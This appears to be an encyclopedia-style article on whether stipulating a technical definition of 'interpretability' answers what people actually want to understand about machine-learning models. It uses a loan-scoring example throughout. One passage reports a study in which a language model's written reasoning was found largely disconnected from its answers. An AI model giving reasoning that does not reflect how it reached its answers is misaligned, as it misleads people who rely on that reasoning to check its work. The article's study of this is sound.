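# Defining interpretability by stipulation, and the objection that this saves only the word

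## Interpretability, black boxes and kinds of definition

In machine learning, interpretability is the degree to which people can understand what a model does or why it gives the outputs it gives. Researchers also call a model interpretable when it meets a narrower technical criterion that is easier to check, such as having few variables. One way to end the uncertainty about the word is to stipulate, or simply decide, that it means meeting such a criterion. Critics object that interpretability concerns what people can know, understand or justify, so this definition keeps the word but leaves the original question unanswered. The dispute depends partly on how machine-learning models work and partly on what a definition can do.

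### Trained models

A model is a function that takes measurements as input and returns a prediction. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, write it as f<sub>θ</sub>(x), where x is the input and θ is the parameters, the function's adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers using past data. Developers choose the model's general form, the training procedure and the data. The philosopher Carlos Zednik (2019) points out in *Solving the Black Box Problem* that they do not usually choose the parameters' final values, so they do not wholly determine how the model solves its problem.

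Take a lender that scores loan applications with this formula:

score = 2j − 3m + s

Here j is the applicant's years in the job, m the number of missed payments in the last year, and s the applicant's savings in months of rent. The lender approves applicants who score 4 or more. An applicant with three years in the job, one missed payment and two months' rent saved scores 6 − 3 + 2 = 5 and gets the loan. With a second missed payment, the same applicant would score 2 and be refused, but one more year in the job or two more months of savings would raise the score to 4.

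The formula is a linear model, which multiplies each variable by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The weights (2, −3 and 1) are its parameters, and the lender could set them by hand or let a training procedure fit them to records of old loans. A missed payment lowers the score by three points whatever else is true of the applicant. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) reports that the American credit-scoring company FICO trains its credit models with logistic regression and cites interpretability as a reason for the choice. Logistic regression converts a weighted sum of this kind into a probability.

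A decision tree replaces the sum with a series of questions. Did the applicant miss more than one payment? If so, the loan is refused. If not, has the applicant held the job for at least two years? If so, the loan is approved; if not, it is approved only if the applicant has four months' rent in savings. The applicant from the example gets a loan after two questions, without a check on savings. Each applicant follows one path, so a single decision can be short even when the whole tree is very large.

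A neural network computes many weighted sums, passes each through a nonlinear function, and feeds the results into further sums, layer after layer. A very small one for the same lender might compute j − 2m and s − j, replace any negative result with zero, then add three times the first to twice the second. The applicant from the example gets 1 and −1; the −1 becomes 0, so the total is 3. If the applicant saves another month's rent, the total stays the same, but a further month adds two points. For somebody with the same initial savings but only one year in the job, the first extra month would add two. The effect of a month's savings depends on the other variables, so no single weight in the network gives it. A reader can work this out on paper for two sums, but large networks have billions of parameters. Zednik judges it almost impossible to understand or predict how a given input becomes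 a given output when so many values interact nonlinearly.

### Why people ask for interpretability

Developers normally judge a model by comparing its predictions with known answers on data held back from training. Lipton observes that the demand for interpretability arises where this test leaves out something that matters in use. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, trace the demand to problems that people have not fully formalised. A lender may want its loan approvals to be fair without being able to list every form of unfairness in advance. Someone who can inspect the reasoning behind the approvals can look for faults that nobody listed. Doshi-Velez and Kim see no need for explanation where mistakes have only minor consequences, or where long experience has shown that a system works, and they give sorting mail by postal code as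 one example.

The best-known case of a hidden fault is a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia, described by Rich Caruana and colleagues and recounted by Lipton. The model assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern in the records was real, because hospitals had treated asthma patients more aggressively and more of them had survived. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed care most urgently would have taken that treatment away. Testing on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the fault, because those records would have contained the same pattern. But a doctor who could see "asthma lowers risk" in the model would have questioned it at once.

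Sometimes a model gives a wrong result because its inputs are wrong. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) discuss COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts use to predict reoffending. It can require more than 130 variables, and typing errors in them affect the result. People may have spent extra years in prison because of such errors, which would have been easier to catch in a simpler, open model.

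People also ask for interpretability for the sake of trust. Lipton remarks that if trust only means confidence that a model is accurate, evidence of accuracy should be enough without interpretability. Rudin and colleagues explain the connection better: an interpretable model lets its users decide whether to trust it, and they may well decide not to. The doctor who finds the asthma rule, for example, gains a reason to distrust the model.

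Interpretability also matters to the person a decision affects. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union summarised its ruling that the company behind the assessment must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how, and can challenge the decision. Handing over the algorithm alone would not be enough. The court suggested telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result. A Colorado law addresses part of the same concern. From 1 January 2027, banks must show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan and give them a way to correct mistakes, as Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*. In the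 loan example, an applicant who learns that the lender counted two missed payments can reply that there was only one, and can work out that the correction raises the score from 2 to 5.

### The black box problem

A black box is a model whose users cannot tell how or why it reaches its outputs. According to Rudin and colleagues, this can happen because the formula is too complicated for any human to understand or because its owner keeps it secret. If the lender never publishes its formula, the model is a black box to every applicant, even though the formula requires only simple arithmetic.

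The black box problem arises when people have to rely on, correct or answer for outputs whose reasons they cannot find out. Zednik analyses it with a definition from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who wrote about computer simulations in science. A system is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Zednik takes these to be the steps or states that the person could cite to explain the output. On this analysis, opacity is a lack of knowledge, and a system can be opaque only to someone, not in itself.

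The relevant elements also vary with the person. The bank clerk who types in an application needs to know what the fields mean and which output to pass on. The engineer who maintains the system needs to know what happens between input and output. Zednik adds that engineers can usually access every parameter of a neural network and are still often the first to ask for an explanation, so a full list of parameters evidently does not provide one. The European court made a similar point about customers in its remark on handing over the algorithm.

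### Three kinds of definition

People who define a word may be doing different things, with different standards for success. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) distinguishes three kinds of definition that matter for the dispute over interpretability.

A reportive definition (the encyclopedia's term is "descriptive") is meant to state the meaning a word already has, so it can be wrong. For example, a parent who tells a child that "sibling" means "brother" is mistaken, because any sister is a counterexample.

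A stipulative definition assigns a word a meaning by decision, regardless of how people used it before. For example, a tenancy agreement may define "the Property" as the flat at 12 Mill Lane, and it would be silly to object that the word really means something else.

Explication falls somewhere between the two. It replaces a vague concept with a more exact one that should serve the same purpose, keeping the central uses of the word and stipulating the rest. The philosopher David Hitchcock mentions the people who draft labour force surveys and have to decide whether a person without paid work counts as unemployed. Ordinary usage doesn't settle whether a student who would take a job if one came along is unemployed, so the designers might decide to count only people who have looked for work in the past four weeks. They can classify the student either way, but a definition that made a surgeon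 in full-time work unemployed would be a failure, however exact it was. Rudolf Carnap, from whom the encyclopedia takes the term "explication", also set out rules for judging such replacements.

A stipulation cannot be false because it makes no claim about usage or the world. The encyclopedia illustrates this with an invented word. Let a "raimex" be a rational, imaginative, experiencing being. It is then certain that raimexes are rational, and nobody has to examine one to find out. But a stipulation should not allow anyone to establish essentially new claims, a requirement that logicians call conservativeness. Nobody can discover anything about the moon, for example, by introducing a word. Formally, if L is the language before the definition and L<sup>+</sup> is the language with the new term added, then any sentence of L that is provable in L<sup>+</sup> must already be provable in L.

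A stipulation can go wrong without being false. It may not settle how to use the term, as when "interpretable" is defined as "having few variables" and no one gives a number. It may be useless. A lender could define a loan as "green" when its application number is even, but no one would have a reason to care which loans were green. Or it may mislead. If a landlord's small print defines "furnished" as "containing at least one chair", an advertisement for a furnished flat can be accurate by that definition, yet people who answer it will expect a bed. The risk of misleading readers is greatest with a familiar word, because they go on understanding it in the old sense, and "interpretable" is a familiar word with favourable connotations.

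### A word without an agreed meaning

The definition of interpretability that researchers repeat most readily is Doshi-Velez and Kim's informal one, "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". They start from a dictionary entry for "interpret", so the definition is reportive in origin, and as a report it seems about right. But it leaves open which human must find the terms understandable and how anyone would measure that. Doshi-Velez and Kim acknowledge that a formal definition of explanation remains elusive, and they describe how researchers managed without one. Some showed that a system was useful in an application and inferred that it must be interpretable somehow. Others declared a class of models interpretable and then looked for the most accurate model in it. Doshi-Velez and Kim think both practices rest largely on the idea that "you'll know it when you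 see it".

Lipton had been harsher a year earlier, objecting that papers kept claiming their models were interpretable without defining the term. Either everyone agreed on a definition that no one had written down, or the term was ill-defined. Lipton concluded from the literature that it had no agreed meaning and covered several distinct ideas. Some researchers meant that a person can see how the model works, while others meant that someone can give a useful account of an output after the fact. People are often interpretable only in the second sense, since they can explain a decision although nobody can trace what happened in their brains.

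The disagreement extends to even the simplest models. In *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, Lipton (2017) says that a linear model is interpretable if the word means "simple", maybe if it means "able to give verbal explanations", and not if it means "able to explain what in the world the predictions depend on". For a human decision-maker, the answers are nearly the opposite. Anyone can see that the loan formula subtracts three points for a missed payment, but nothing in the formula helps explain why people who miss payments might fail to repay. An experienced loan officer could talk about that at length but could not write out their own judgment as a sum.

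Ten years on, researchers still report the same situation. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had a language model answer a fixed set of questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Explainability is a somewhat wider topic than interpretability. About 77% of the papers proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what the explanations were supposed to achieve. These figures are rough, since the language model agreed with the researchers' own answers in 88% of a sample of just 25, but an error of that size would hardly mean that the field has settled definitions. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, write that what formal conditions make a model interpretable "remains an open question", and they offer their own theory to answer it. Gambhir and colleagues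 instead adopt working definitions for their review and leave open whether those definitions are good.

Lipton recommended that anyone who asserts that a model is interpretable should first fix a specific definition. A researcher can easily do this by stipulating that "interpretable" means some property a computer can check, and nobody will be able to show that the definition is false. But the doctor, the phone customer and the loan applicant were asking for something before the researcher chose that definition, which raises the question of whether one may simply choose a technical meaning.

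## Technical criteria offered as definitions

Researchers have already chosen many technical meanings for "interpretable", and these do not pick out the same models. Three versions of the lender's model bring out the differences. The loan formula is the one described earlier, 2j − 3m + s, with approval at 4 points or more. The long formula has the same shape but adds up 300 weighted variables, most of them from applicants' bank records. The small network also comes from the earlier discussion, and in one line it is

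3 × max(0, j − 2m) + 2 × max(0, s − j)

where max(0, …) replaces a negative number with zero.

### Conditions on a model's form

The simplest criterion is a limit on the number of variables. A linear model meets it if at most k of its weights are nonzero, which anyone can check from the list of weights. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes sparsity as a useful measure of interpretability for structured data because people can handle at most 7 ± 2 items at once. With k = 7, the loan formula passes, as does the small network, which uses only three variables, but the long formula fails. The criterion does not mention a user, although the choice of 7 depends on how many items people can handle.

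For decision trees the usual measures are depth, which is the largest number of questions on any path, and the number of leaves, the end points where the tree gives a decision. The lender's tree from earlier has depth three and four leaves. A tree that must ask some applicants about all 300 variables has depth 300. Rudin and colleagues build the number of leaves into training by searching for the tree that minimises

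average error + C × number of leaves

where C is the price of a leaf. On a standard test problem, a tree found this way had 9 leaves and classified 73% of new cases correctly. An older method, which adds questions one at a time and never revises them, produced a tree with 16 leaves that got 69% right.

Additivity and monotonicity concern how variables combine, however many there are. A model is additive if its score is a sum of separate contributions,

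f(x) = f<sub>1</sub>(x<sub>1</sub>) + f<sub>2</sub>(x<sub>2</sub>) + … + f<sub>n</sub>(x<sub>n</sub>)

so that the effect of one variable never depends on another. The loan formula and the long formula are both additive. The small network is not, as the earlier example of an extra month's savings showed.

A model is monotone in a variable if raising that variable, with the others held fixed, always moves the score in the same direction or leaves it unchanged. Every linear model is monotone in every variable because each weight has a fixed sign, so the long formula passes again. The small network fails, giving 8 points to an applicant with one year in the job, one missed payment and five months' savings, but only 6 to the same applicant after another year.

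Both conditions can be checked from the model alone. In practice people usually also want the direction of the effect to be right, which requires some knowledge of the field. A pneumonia model with a fixed negative weight for asthma is monotone, and it fails only if someone who knows medicine has specified that asthma must not lower the predicted risk.

Rudin does not choose among these conditions and thinks that no single definition could serve every field. Rudin and colleagues instead define an interpretable model as one that obeys constraints, specific to its field of use, that make the model, its predictions or the data easier for people to understand. Training becomes a search for the model f that minimises

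(1/n) Σ Loss(f, z<sub>i</sub>) + C × InterpretabilityPenalty(f), subject to InterpretabilityConstraint(f)

Here z<sub>1</sub> to z<sub>n</sub> are the training cases and Loss measures the error on each. The penalty adds to the total according to some property of the model, the constraint rules some models out completely, and C sets the balance between error and penalty. Suppose the loan formula misjudges 18% of past loans and the long formula 15%, and the penalty is the number of variables. With C = 0.001, the totals are 0.18 + 0.003 = 0.183 and 0.15 + 0.3 = 0.45, so the loan formula has the lower total. With C = 0.00001, they are 0.18003 and 0.153, so the long formula does.

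No one can use this definition to judge either formula until they have specified the penalty and the constraint. Rudin and colleagues intend this. They argue that measures of interpretability vary from problem to problem, as measures of accuracy do, and that few people would find a photograph classifier interpretable because it used only a few pixels. The sparsest model is not always the best choice for tables of data either. For loan decisions, they suggest combining several small models, such as one for length of credit and another for history of default. They recommend showing experts a range of candidate models and using the experts' reasons for preferring one to refine the measure.

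Rudin and colleagues also concede that a solution to the training problem might not be interpretable enough to use. That concession would make no sense if "interpretable" meant meeting whatever constraints the developers had set. The definition gives human understanding as the purpose of the constraints, and they evidently consider that purpose when they judge the result.

Gambhir and colleagues tie interpretability more closely to a model's form. In their review of machine learning in physics, interpretability concerns whether someone can understand or approximate how a model reaches its output. They call it "entirely data and domain-knowledge agnostic" and argue that Newton's law of gravity is equally interpretable whether the gravitational constant has its measured value or the value 1. They treat the fit between a model and what physicists know about the world as a separate property,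 explainability. Under their definition, the loan formula would be just as interpretable if it awarded three points for every missed payment.

The review sets no threshold for interpretability. It ranks simple formulas with few parameters at the top, collections of decision trees lower and deep networks near the bottom, and it likens interpretability to description length, roughly the length of the shortest full description of a model. The long formula takes 300 weights to write down, so it ranks below the loan formula. But the physicists also make two remarks that do not fit a definition based only on a model's form. They treat even a simple model as uninterpretable if its owner keeps it secret, and they call their ranking subjective because the designer or user decides what they can interpret.

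### Lipton's three kinds of transparency

Lipton divides transparency into simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency. A model is simulatable if a person given the inputs and parameters can work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. The loan formula takes five steps per applicant: two multiplications, a subtraction, an addition and a comparison with 4. The small network takes nine steps, and the long formula takes 600, or fifty minutes at five seconds a step.

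If "reasonable" means ten minutes, the long formula fails and the small network passes, although people usually call linear models interpretable and neural networks opaque. Lipton concludes that no linear model, rule list or decision tree is interpretable just because of its type, since a large enough one can be less transparent than a compact network. Lipton admits that what counts as reasonable is subjective, but human limits keep the disagreement within a few orders of magnitude. For trees, it also matters whether a person has to read the whole model or only run it. A full tree of depth ten contains 1,023 questions, but running it on one input takes only ten of them.

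Decomposability requires an intuitive explanation for each input, parameter and calculation. The long formula can meet this requirement if its variables are things like "rent paid late in March" and not "customer segment 14", even though nobody could work through it quickly. The small network is a doubtful case because it is hard to say what j − 2m stands for. Lipton warns that weights can seem more meaningful than they are. The association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has variables for old age, infancy and weak immunity. The weight on savings might likewise change sign once the lender adds income to the long formula.

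Algorithmic transparency is a property of the training procedure. Lipton notes that, for a linear model, one can prove training converges to a unique solution, while the methods for training deep networks have no such guarantee on new problems. If the lender fits both formulas by a standard method with this guarantee, both meet the condition and the small network does not. The condition does not refer to a user, whereas simulatability explicitly mentions a person and decomposability implies one, since an explanation has to be intuitive to somebody.

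### Computational complexity

Simulatability depends on how much work a person has to do. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, consider instead how much work a computer has to do to answer questions about a model's outputs. They restrict inputs and outputs to yes or no, and they compare whole classes of models. With respect to a question Q, a class C<sub>1</sub> is strictly more "c-interpretable" than a class C<sub>2</sub> if

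Q for C<sub>1</sub> lies in K<sub>1</sub>, Q for C<sub>2</sub> is hard for K<sub>2</sub>, and K<sub>1</sub> ⊊ K<sub>2</sub>

K<sub>1</sub> and K<sub>2</sub> are complexity classes, which group problems by how fast the work of solving them grows with their size. The last condition means that K<sub>2</sub> contains every problem in K<sub>1</sub> and some harder ones.

A yes-or-no version of the loan formula shows what the questions are. It gives 2 points for at least two years in the job, 3 for no missed payments and 1 for at least two months' savings, and the lender again approves at 4. An applicant with the job and the clean record but no savings gets 5 points and the loan. Barceló and colleagues ask three main questions about such a case:

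- What is the smallest number of changes that would reverse the decision? Here it is one, since a missed payment brings the applicant down to 2.
- What is the smallest set of facts about the applicant that guarantees the decision, whatever the other facts are? Here it is the job together with the clean record, which give 5 points even without savings. Neither is enough alone.
- If only some facts are fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to approval? With a clean record and nothing else fixed, it is three out of four.

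They add a simpler version of the second question, which is whether a given set of facts guarantees the decision. With three variables, anyone can answer all of these by trying every case. With 300 yes-or-no variables there are 2<sup>300</sup> possible applicants, or about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>, so a computer needs a shortcut. Whether it has one depends on the class of model and on the question:

| Question | Decision diagrams | Linear models | Neural networks |
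|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that reverses the decision | PTIME | PTIME | NP-complete |
| Smallest set of facts that guarantees it | NP-complete | PTIME | Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup>-complete |
| Does a given set of facts guarantee it? | PTIME | PTIME | coNP-complete |
| Number of ways to get approval | PTIME | #P-complete | #P-complete |

A decision diagram is a decision tree whose branches may rejoin. In the kind used here, no path repeats a question. PTIME means the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, which usually makes it manageable. For the other entries, nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe there is none. They also believe that Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup>-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones, and that #P-complete problems are harder still.

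Neural networks never do better than the other models in the table, which agrees with the common view of them. Whether linear models or decision diagrams do better depends on the task. To find the smallest set of facts that guarantees a linear model's decision, a computer can rank the facts by how much each contributes and add them, largest first, until the decision is guaranteed. No such shortcut is known for decision diagrams, and the problem is NP-complete even for ordinary trees. Counting is easier for decision diagrams, because the computer can start at the end points and work back, getting the count at each question from the counts below it. For a linear model, it has to count the combinations of weights that stay within a limit, which is a version of the knapsack problem.

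Counting is difficult only when the weights can be very large numbers, a detail that no applicant would notice. If the long formula has yes-or-no variables and whole-number weights between −10 and 10, its total lies between −3,000 and 3,000. A computer can go through the variables one by one and record how many combinations reach each total, which takes about 1.8 million table entries and very little time.

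This criterion compares two classes of models on a given question and cannot assess a single model. It therefore does not separate the loan formula from the long formula, since both are linear models. Using a finer analysis, Barceló and colleagues prove that networks with 6 layers are more c-interpretable than networks with 36 on the smallest-change question, if the weights have limited precision and a standard assumption about complexity classes holds. Bassan, Amir and colleagues extend the approach to ensembles, which pool the outputs of several models, in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025), and *Additive Models Explained* (2025) extends it to additive models.

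Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that the definition does not mention a user. They call complexity a "formal proxy", deny that it is the definitive notion of interpretability, and present their results as a study of how well a formal measure matches folk wisdom about a subjective concept.

### Agreement between a model and a user

Pan and Zhang (2021), in *The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models*, put the user into the formula. Their definition compares two systems, A and B, where A can be a person and B a model. B is δ-interpretable by A on a case x if A can process x and

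dist(f<sup>A</sup>(x), f<sup>B</sup>(x)) < δ

Here f<sup>A</sup>(x) and f<sup>B</sup>(x) are the two outputs, dist measures how far apart they are, and δ is the tolerance. B is δ-interpretable by A to degree u, where u is the share of cases in which the distance between the outputs is within the tolerance.

Suppose a loan officer scores ten applicants without seeing the loan formula's results. The officer's score matches the formula's for five applicants, is half a point off for three, two points off for one, and three points off for the last, whose missed payment the officer overlooked. With δ = 1, eight of the ten gaps are small enough, so u = 0.8. With δ = 0.25, u falls to 0.5, and with δ = 4 it rises to 1. Pan and Zhang recommend a small δ but do not fix a value.

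This measures agreement, since the officer gave an opinion of the applicants and did not try to predict the formula's output. An officer who knows the formula by heart but thinks it too harsh on missed payments will give different scores, and the formula will count as poorly interpretable by that officer. Another officer who has never seen the long formula might reach the same decision on nine applicants out of ten by looking at three or four variables. The formula would then be interpretable by that officer to degree 0.9, regardless of its length.

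Pan and Zhang have a stricter version for systems whose intermediate results are visible, which requires the user to come within δ of the model at every step. For the applicant with three years in the job, one missed payment and two months' savings, the loan formula goes from 6 to 3 to 5. An officer who reaches 5 on a hunch matches the formula's output but not its steps. The user may have extra steps that the model lacks, so A can understand B without B understanding A.

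Pan and Zhang call a model completely human-interpretable if it matches a human process in this way on all cases, or very nearly all. They offer this as a mathematical definition, but explain that nobody can apply it directly, because people may have infinitely many ways of recognising a handwritten 4 and are not aware of all of them. Their training method therefore uses a proxy, in which a user looks at what each unit of a network responds to and judges whether that corresponds to a meaningful concept.

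### Equivariance and symmetries

A model and its user may describe the same case in different terms. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, allow for this by adding a translation. Let m be the model, h the user's own way of reaching an answer, and τ the translation from the model's terms into the user's. The model is interpretable to the user if

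τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)) for every input x

Mathematicians draw such an equation as a square with two routes between opposite corners, and say the diagram commutes if both routes always give the same result. For the input (3, 1, 2), one route applies the loan formula, which gives a score of 5 and an output of 1, and then translates that output as "approve". The other route translates the input first, so the user hears of three years in the job, one missed payment and two months' savings, and works out an answer. If the user's answer is also "approve", and the routes agree for every other possible applicant, the formula is completely interpretable to that user. If they agree only for some applicants, it is partly interpretable. Barbiero and colleagues call this agreement between the routes inference equivariance.

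As they point out, any function is therefore interpretable in principle, because some combination of translation and user will satisfy the equation. The long formula meets the condition if the user always reaches its answers, while the loan formula fails it if the user is a newcomer who cannot. Checking the condition case by case is infeasible for large models, since 300 yes-or-no variables give 2<sup>300</sup> cases. Even 100 black-and-white pixels give 2<sup>100</sup> cases, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, which is far too many to check. Barbiero and colleagues wrongly write that this exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is usually estimated at around 10<sup>80</sup>.

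The proposed remedy is to route the computation through a few concepts. If the long formula's decision depended only on five yes-or-no concepts, such as whether the applicant has a steady income, the user would have 32 cases to compare. A user with the formula on paper could also avoid comparing cases by proving that their own method computes the same sum.

A user might predict every output and still not know how the model works. In January 2026, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, therefore described prediction as "essential (but not enough)". They define interpretable models as those that satisfy four conditions, which they call symmetries because in each of them some structure survives a transformation:

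- Inference equivariance is the equation above, except that h must now be a mental model that the user is able to form.
- Information invariance holds if some summary Z of the input X is much smaller than X but keeps everything relevant to the output Y. In symbols, H(Z) ≪ H(X) and I(Y; X | Z) = 0, where H is the amount of information in a variable and I is what X adds about Y for someone who already has Z.
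- Concept-closure invariance holds if the translation preserves meaning, so that an object to which the model's term φ applies is also one to which the user's term τ(φ) applies. It fails if the lender counts a payment as missed when it is a day late and the customer does not.
- Structural invariance holds if the model shares the structural properties of the user's mental models, such as being linear.

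To illustrate structural invariance, the January paper describes a model that responds when exactly one of two features is present. A student who can think only in weighted sums cannot reproduce it, because a weighted sum that rises with each feature alone rises further when both are present. A researcher whose mental models also allow a bend in the line can reproduce it as x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> − 2 × max(0, x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> − 1), so the same model is interpretable to the researcher but not to the student.

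The information condition excludes little by itself, because the one-word summary "approve" or "refuse" contains everything relevant to either formula's decision. The other conditions depend on the user. The loan formula passes for a customer who can add up points and means the same by "missed payment" as the lender. The long formula passes only if the customer's mental models include sums of 300 terms, and the small network fails for a customer who reasons only in weighted sums.

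By June 2026 the list no longer included prediction of the output as a separate condition. *The Standard Interpretable Model*, by Barbiero and colleagues, derives three symmetries from an idealised user with a fixed vocabulary, a way of applying each term to cases, and limited time or computing power.

One symmetry requires the model's concepts to move in the same direction as the user's. If a change g to a case z raises concept w for the user, the model's score for that concept, c<sub>w</sub>, must rise too:

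c<sub>w</sub>(g·z) = ρ(c<sub>w</sub>(z)), with ρ(s) > s

If a customer thinks paying forty days late is a worse lapse than paying two days late, the model's measure of lapses has to rank them the same way, but the size of the difference does not matter.

Another symmetry requires the output f to depend on nothing except the shared concepts c. For every change g near z that leaves all of those concepts as they were,

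f(g·z) = f(z)

The long formula breaks this rule if it gives weight to "customer segment 14" and the customer has no concept that corresponds to it.

The remaining symmetry restricts the way the model combines concepts to functions that the user can handle. If the user can handle linear functions, the condition is that averaging the outputs at equal distances on either side of a point gives the output at that point:

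½ [f(c + δ) + f(c − δ)] = f(c)

For the applicant above, the loan formula gives 4 points with one month's savings and 6 with three. The average is 5, which is also the score with two months' savings. The small network's scores for the same applicant with two, three and four months' savings are 3, 3 and 5. The middle score is below 4, the average of the other two, so the network fails.

The long formula also passes the averaging test, because a sum of 300 terms is just as linear as a sum of three. Barbiero and colleagues remark that no human could meaningfully process a rule with a thousand conditions, however well defined. So to exclude the long formula, the description of the user must include a limit on the number of concepts.

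In their comparison of existing methods, linear models satisfy none of the three symmetries, because nothing in a linear model ensures that its inputs are concepts the user shares. This is only an assumption, which is false for pixels but probably true for years in a job. If it is true, the loan formula satisfies all three symmetries for a user who can handle weighted sums.

Each symmetry has a formula for how badly a model violates it, so the verdict can be a matter of degree. For dependence on shared concepts, Barbiero and colleagues use a scale from 0, where the symmetry holds, to 1. They prompted the language model Qwen2.5 to write out its reasoning along with its answers, and treated that reasoning as the concepts. The scores were above 0.8, which they took to mean that the answers were largely independent of the written reasoning. Steerling-8B, a language model built around labelled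 concepts, scored below 0.1 once they counted about 500 of its roughly 33,000 human-labelled concepts. They note that even 500 is a lot for a person to inspect.

Barbiero and colleagues hold that once the premises about the user are fixed, interpretability is a formal property that researchers can establish without a user study. They leave the choice of premises, and of how to present a model's behaviour, to user studies.

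### Where the verdicts differ

Pan and Zhang present their criteria as definitions, as do all three papers by Barbiero's group, although the group's 2025 paper adds that its definition is not universal. Rudin and colleagues offer a definition that each field has to complete. Gambhir and colleagues adopt theirs for the purposes of a review. Lipton sets out separate notions without choosing one. Only Barceló and colleagues call their criterion a proxy, though Rudin comes close by describing sparsity as "a useful measure". The verdicts below assume that the limit is seven variables or seven questions and that ten minutes is a reasonable time.

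| Criterion | Loan formula | Long formula | Small network | Does it mention a user? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of variables (Rudin) | Passes | Fails | Passes | No | Useful measure |
| Tree depth | Passes as the three-question tree | Fails as a tree that asks about all 300 | Does not apply | No | Possible constraint |
| Additivity | Passes | Passes | Fails | No | Possible constraint |
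| Monotonicity | Passes | Passes | Fails | No | Possible constraint |
| Constrained training (Rudin and colleagues) | Depends on the constraint | Depends on the constraint | Depends on the constraint | Only in its purpose | Definition for each field to complete |
| Form of the model (Gambhir and colleagues) | Ranks high | Ranks lower | Short to describe, so fairly high | Yes, as whoever tries to understand it | Working definition |
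| Simulatability (Lipton) | Passes | Fails | Passes | Yes | One notion among several |
| Decomposability (Lipton) | Passes | Passes if every variable has a plain meaning | Doubtful | By implication | One notion among several |
| Algorithmic transparency (Lipton) | Passes | Passes | Fails | No | One notion among several |
| Computational complexity (Barceló and colleagues) | Same class as the long formula | Same class as the loan formula | Its class is worse on two of the three main questions and level on counting | No | Proxy |
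| Agreement within δ (Pan and Zhang) | 0.8 for the officer in the example | 0.9 for the officer who agrees on nine in ten | Depends on the user | Yes | Definition |
| Inference equivariance (Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) | Passes if the user always reaches its answers | Passes if the user always reaches its answers | Passes if the user always reaches its answers | Yes | Definition |
| Four symmetries (Barbiero and colleagues, January 2026) | Passes for a user who adds up points and shares the lender's meanings | Fails unless the user can reason with 300 terms | Fails for a user who reasons only in weighted sums | Yes | Definition |
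| Three symmetries (Barbiero and colleagues, June 2026) | Passes if the user shares its concepts | Passes on the same condition, unless the premises limit the number of concepts | Fails for a user who can handle only linear functions | Yes, an idealised one | Definition |

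## The argument that stipulation leaves the question unanswered

The philosopher Maya Krishnan (2020) argues in *Against Interpretability* that "interpretability" and related words lack precise meanings when people apply them to algorithms. Without an adequate account of the concept, Krishnan argues, nobody can tell whether a particular technical feature formally defines it.

Researchers often say that a model is interpretable if its users can understand it. According to Pedeferri (2021), in a summary also titled *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan finds this unhelpful because it leaves "understandable" unexplained and because people disagree about what users should understand. Users might need to understand the prediction itself, the workings that produced it or the justification for it. For example, a loan applicant may know that a score of 2 means refusal without knowing how the lender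 calculated it, or may be able to redo the calculation without knowing why a missed payment should lower the score by three points.

Krishnan concludes in the abstract that nobody can assess the proposed definitions. Critics who say that a stipulation saves only the word go further and argue that a criterion adopted by decision leaves people's question open even if everyone can apply it perfectly. Krishnan mentions neither stipulation nor epistemological concepts in the abstract, so the numbered argument below is a reconstruction. Krishnan might not accept all of it, because he also disputes that there is an important black box problem to solve. But the first step fits his description of interpretability as often a means to something else, such as justification or non-discrimination.

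### The argument in steps

1. People ask for interpretability because they lack knowledge, understanding or justification.
2. A technical criterion can hold of a model whatever anyone knows, understands or can justify.
3. So the fact that a model meets the criterion does not by itself show that anyone has gained what they lacked, or could gain it.
4. Adopting the criterion as the definition of "interpretable" adds no fact about the model or about people.
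5. So adopting it does not show that anyone has gained what they lacked either, and the original question is still open.

Step 4 follows from what a stipulation is. If researchers decide that "interpretable" means "having at most seven variables", they can call the loan formula interpretable, but they already knew that it had three variables. The trouble starts when someone goes on to reason like this:

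- Models with at most seven variables are interpretable.
- People can understand interpretable models.
- So people can understand models with at most seven variables.

The first line is true by stipulation. The second is true in the ordinary sense of "interpretable", but in the stipulated sense it only repeats the third, which nobody has shown. The reasoning seems to work because "interpretable" is used in different senses in the first two lines, so anyone who reasons this way answers a different question from the one the applicant asked.

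Step 3 is less secure than it looks, because interpretability is about what people *could* understand. A model can be interpretable before anyone has looked at it, just as sugar is soluble even in a sealed jar. Sugar's structure explains why it dissolves, and that structure doesn't depend on whether there is water nearby. Similarly, a criterion that doesn't depend on what anyone now knows might still be a perfect guide to what people could find out. To support step 3, critics need cases in which a model meets the criterion and people still cannot understand what they wanted to understand. The long formula is such a case for additivity, since it is a plain sum but has 300 terms.

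### Renaming the variables

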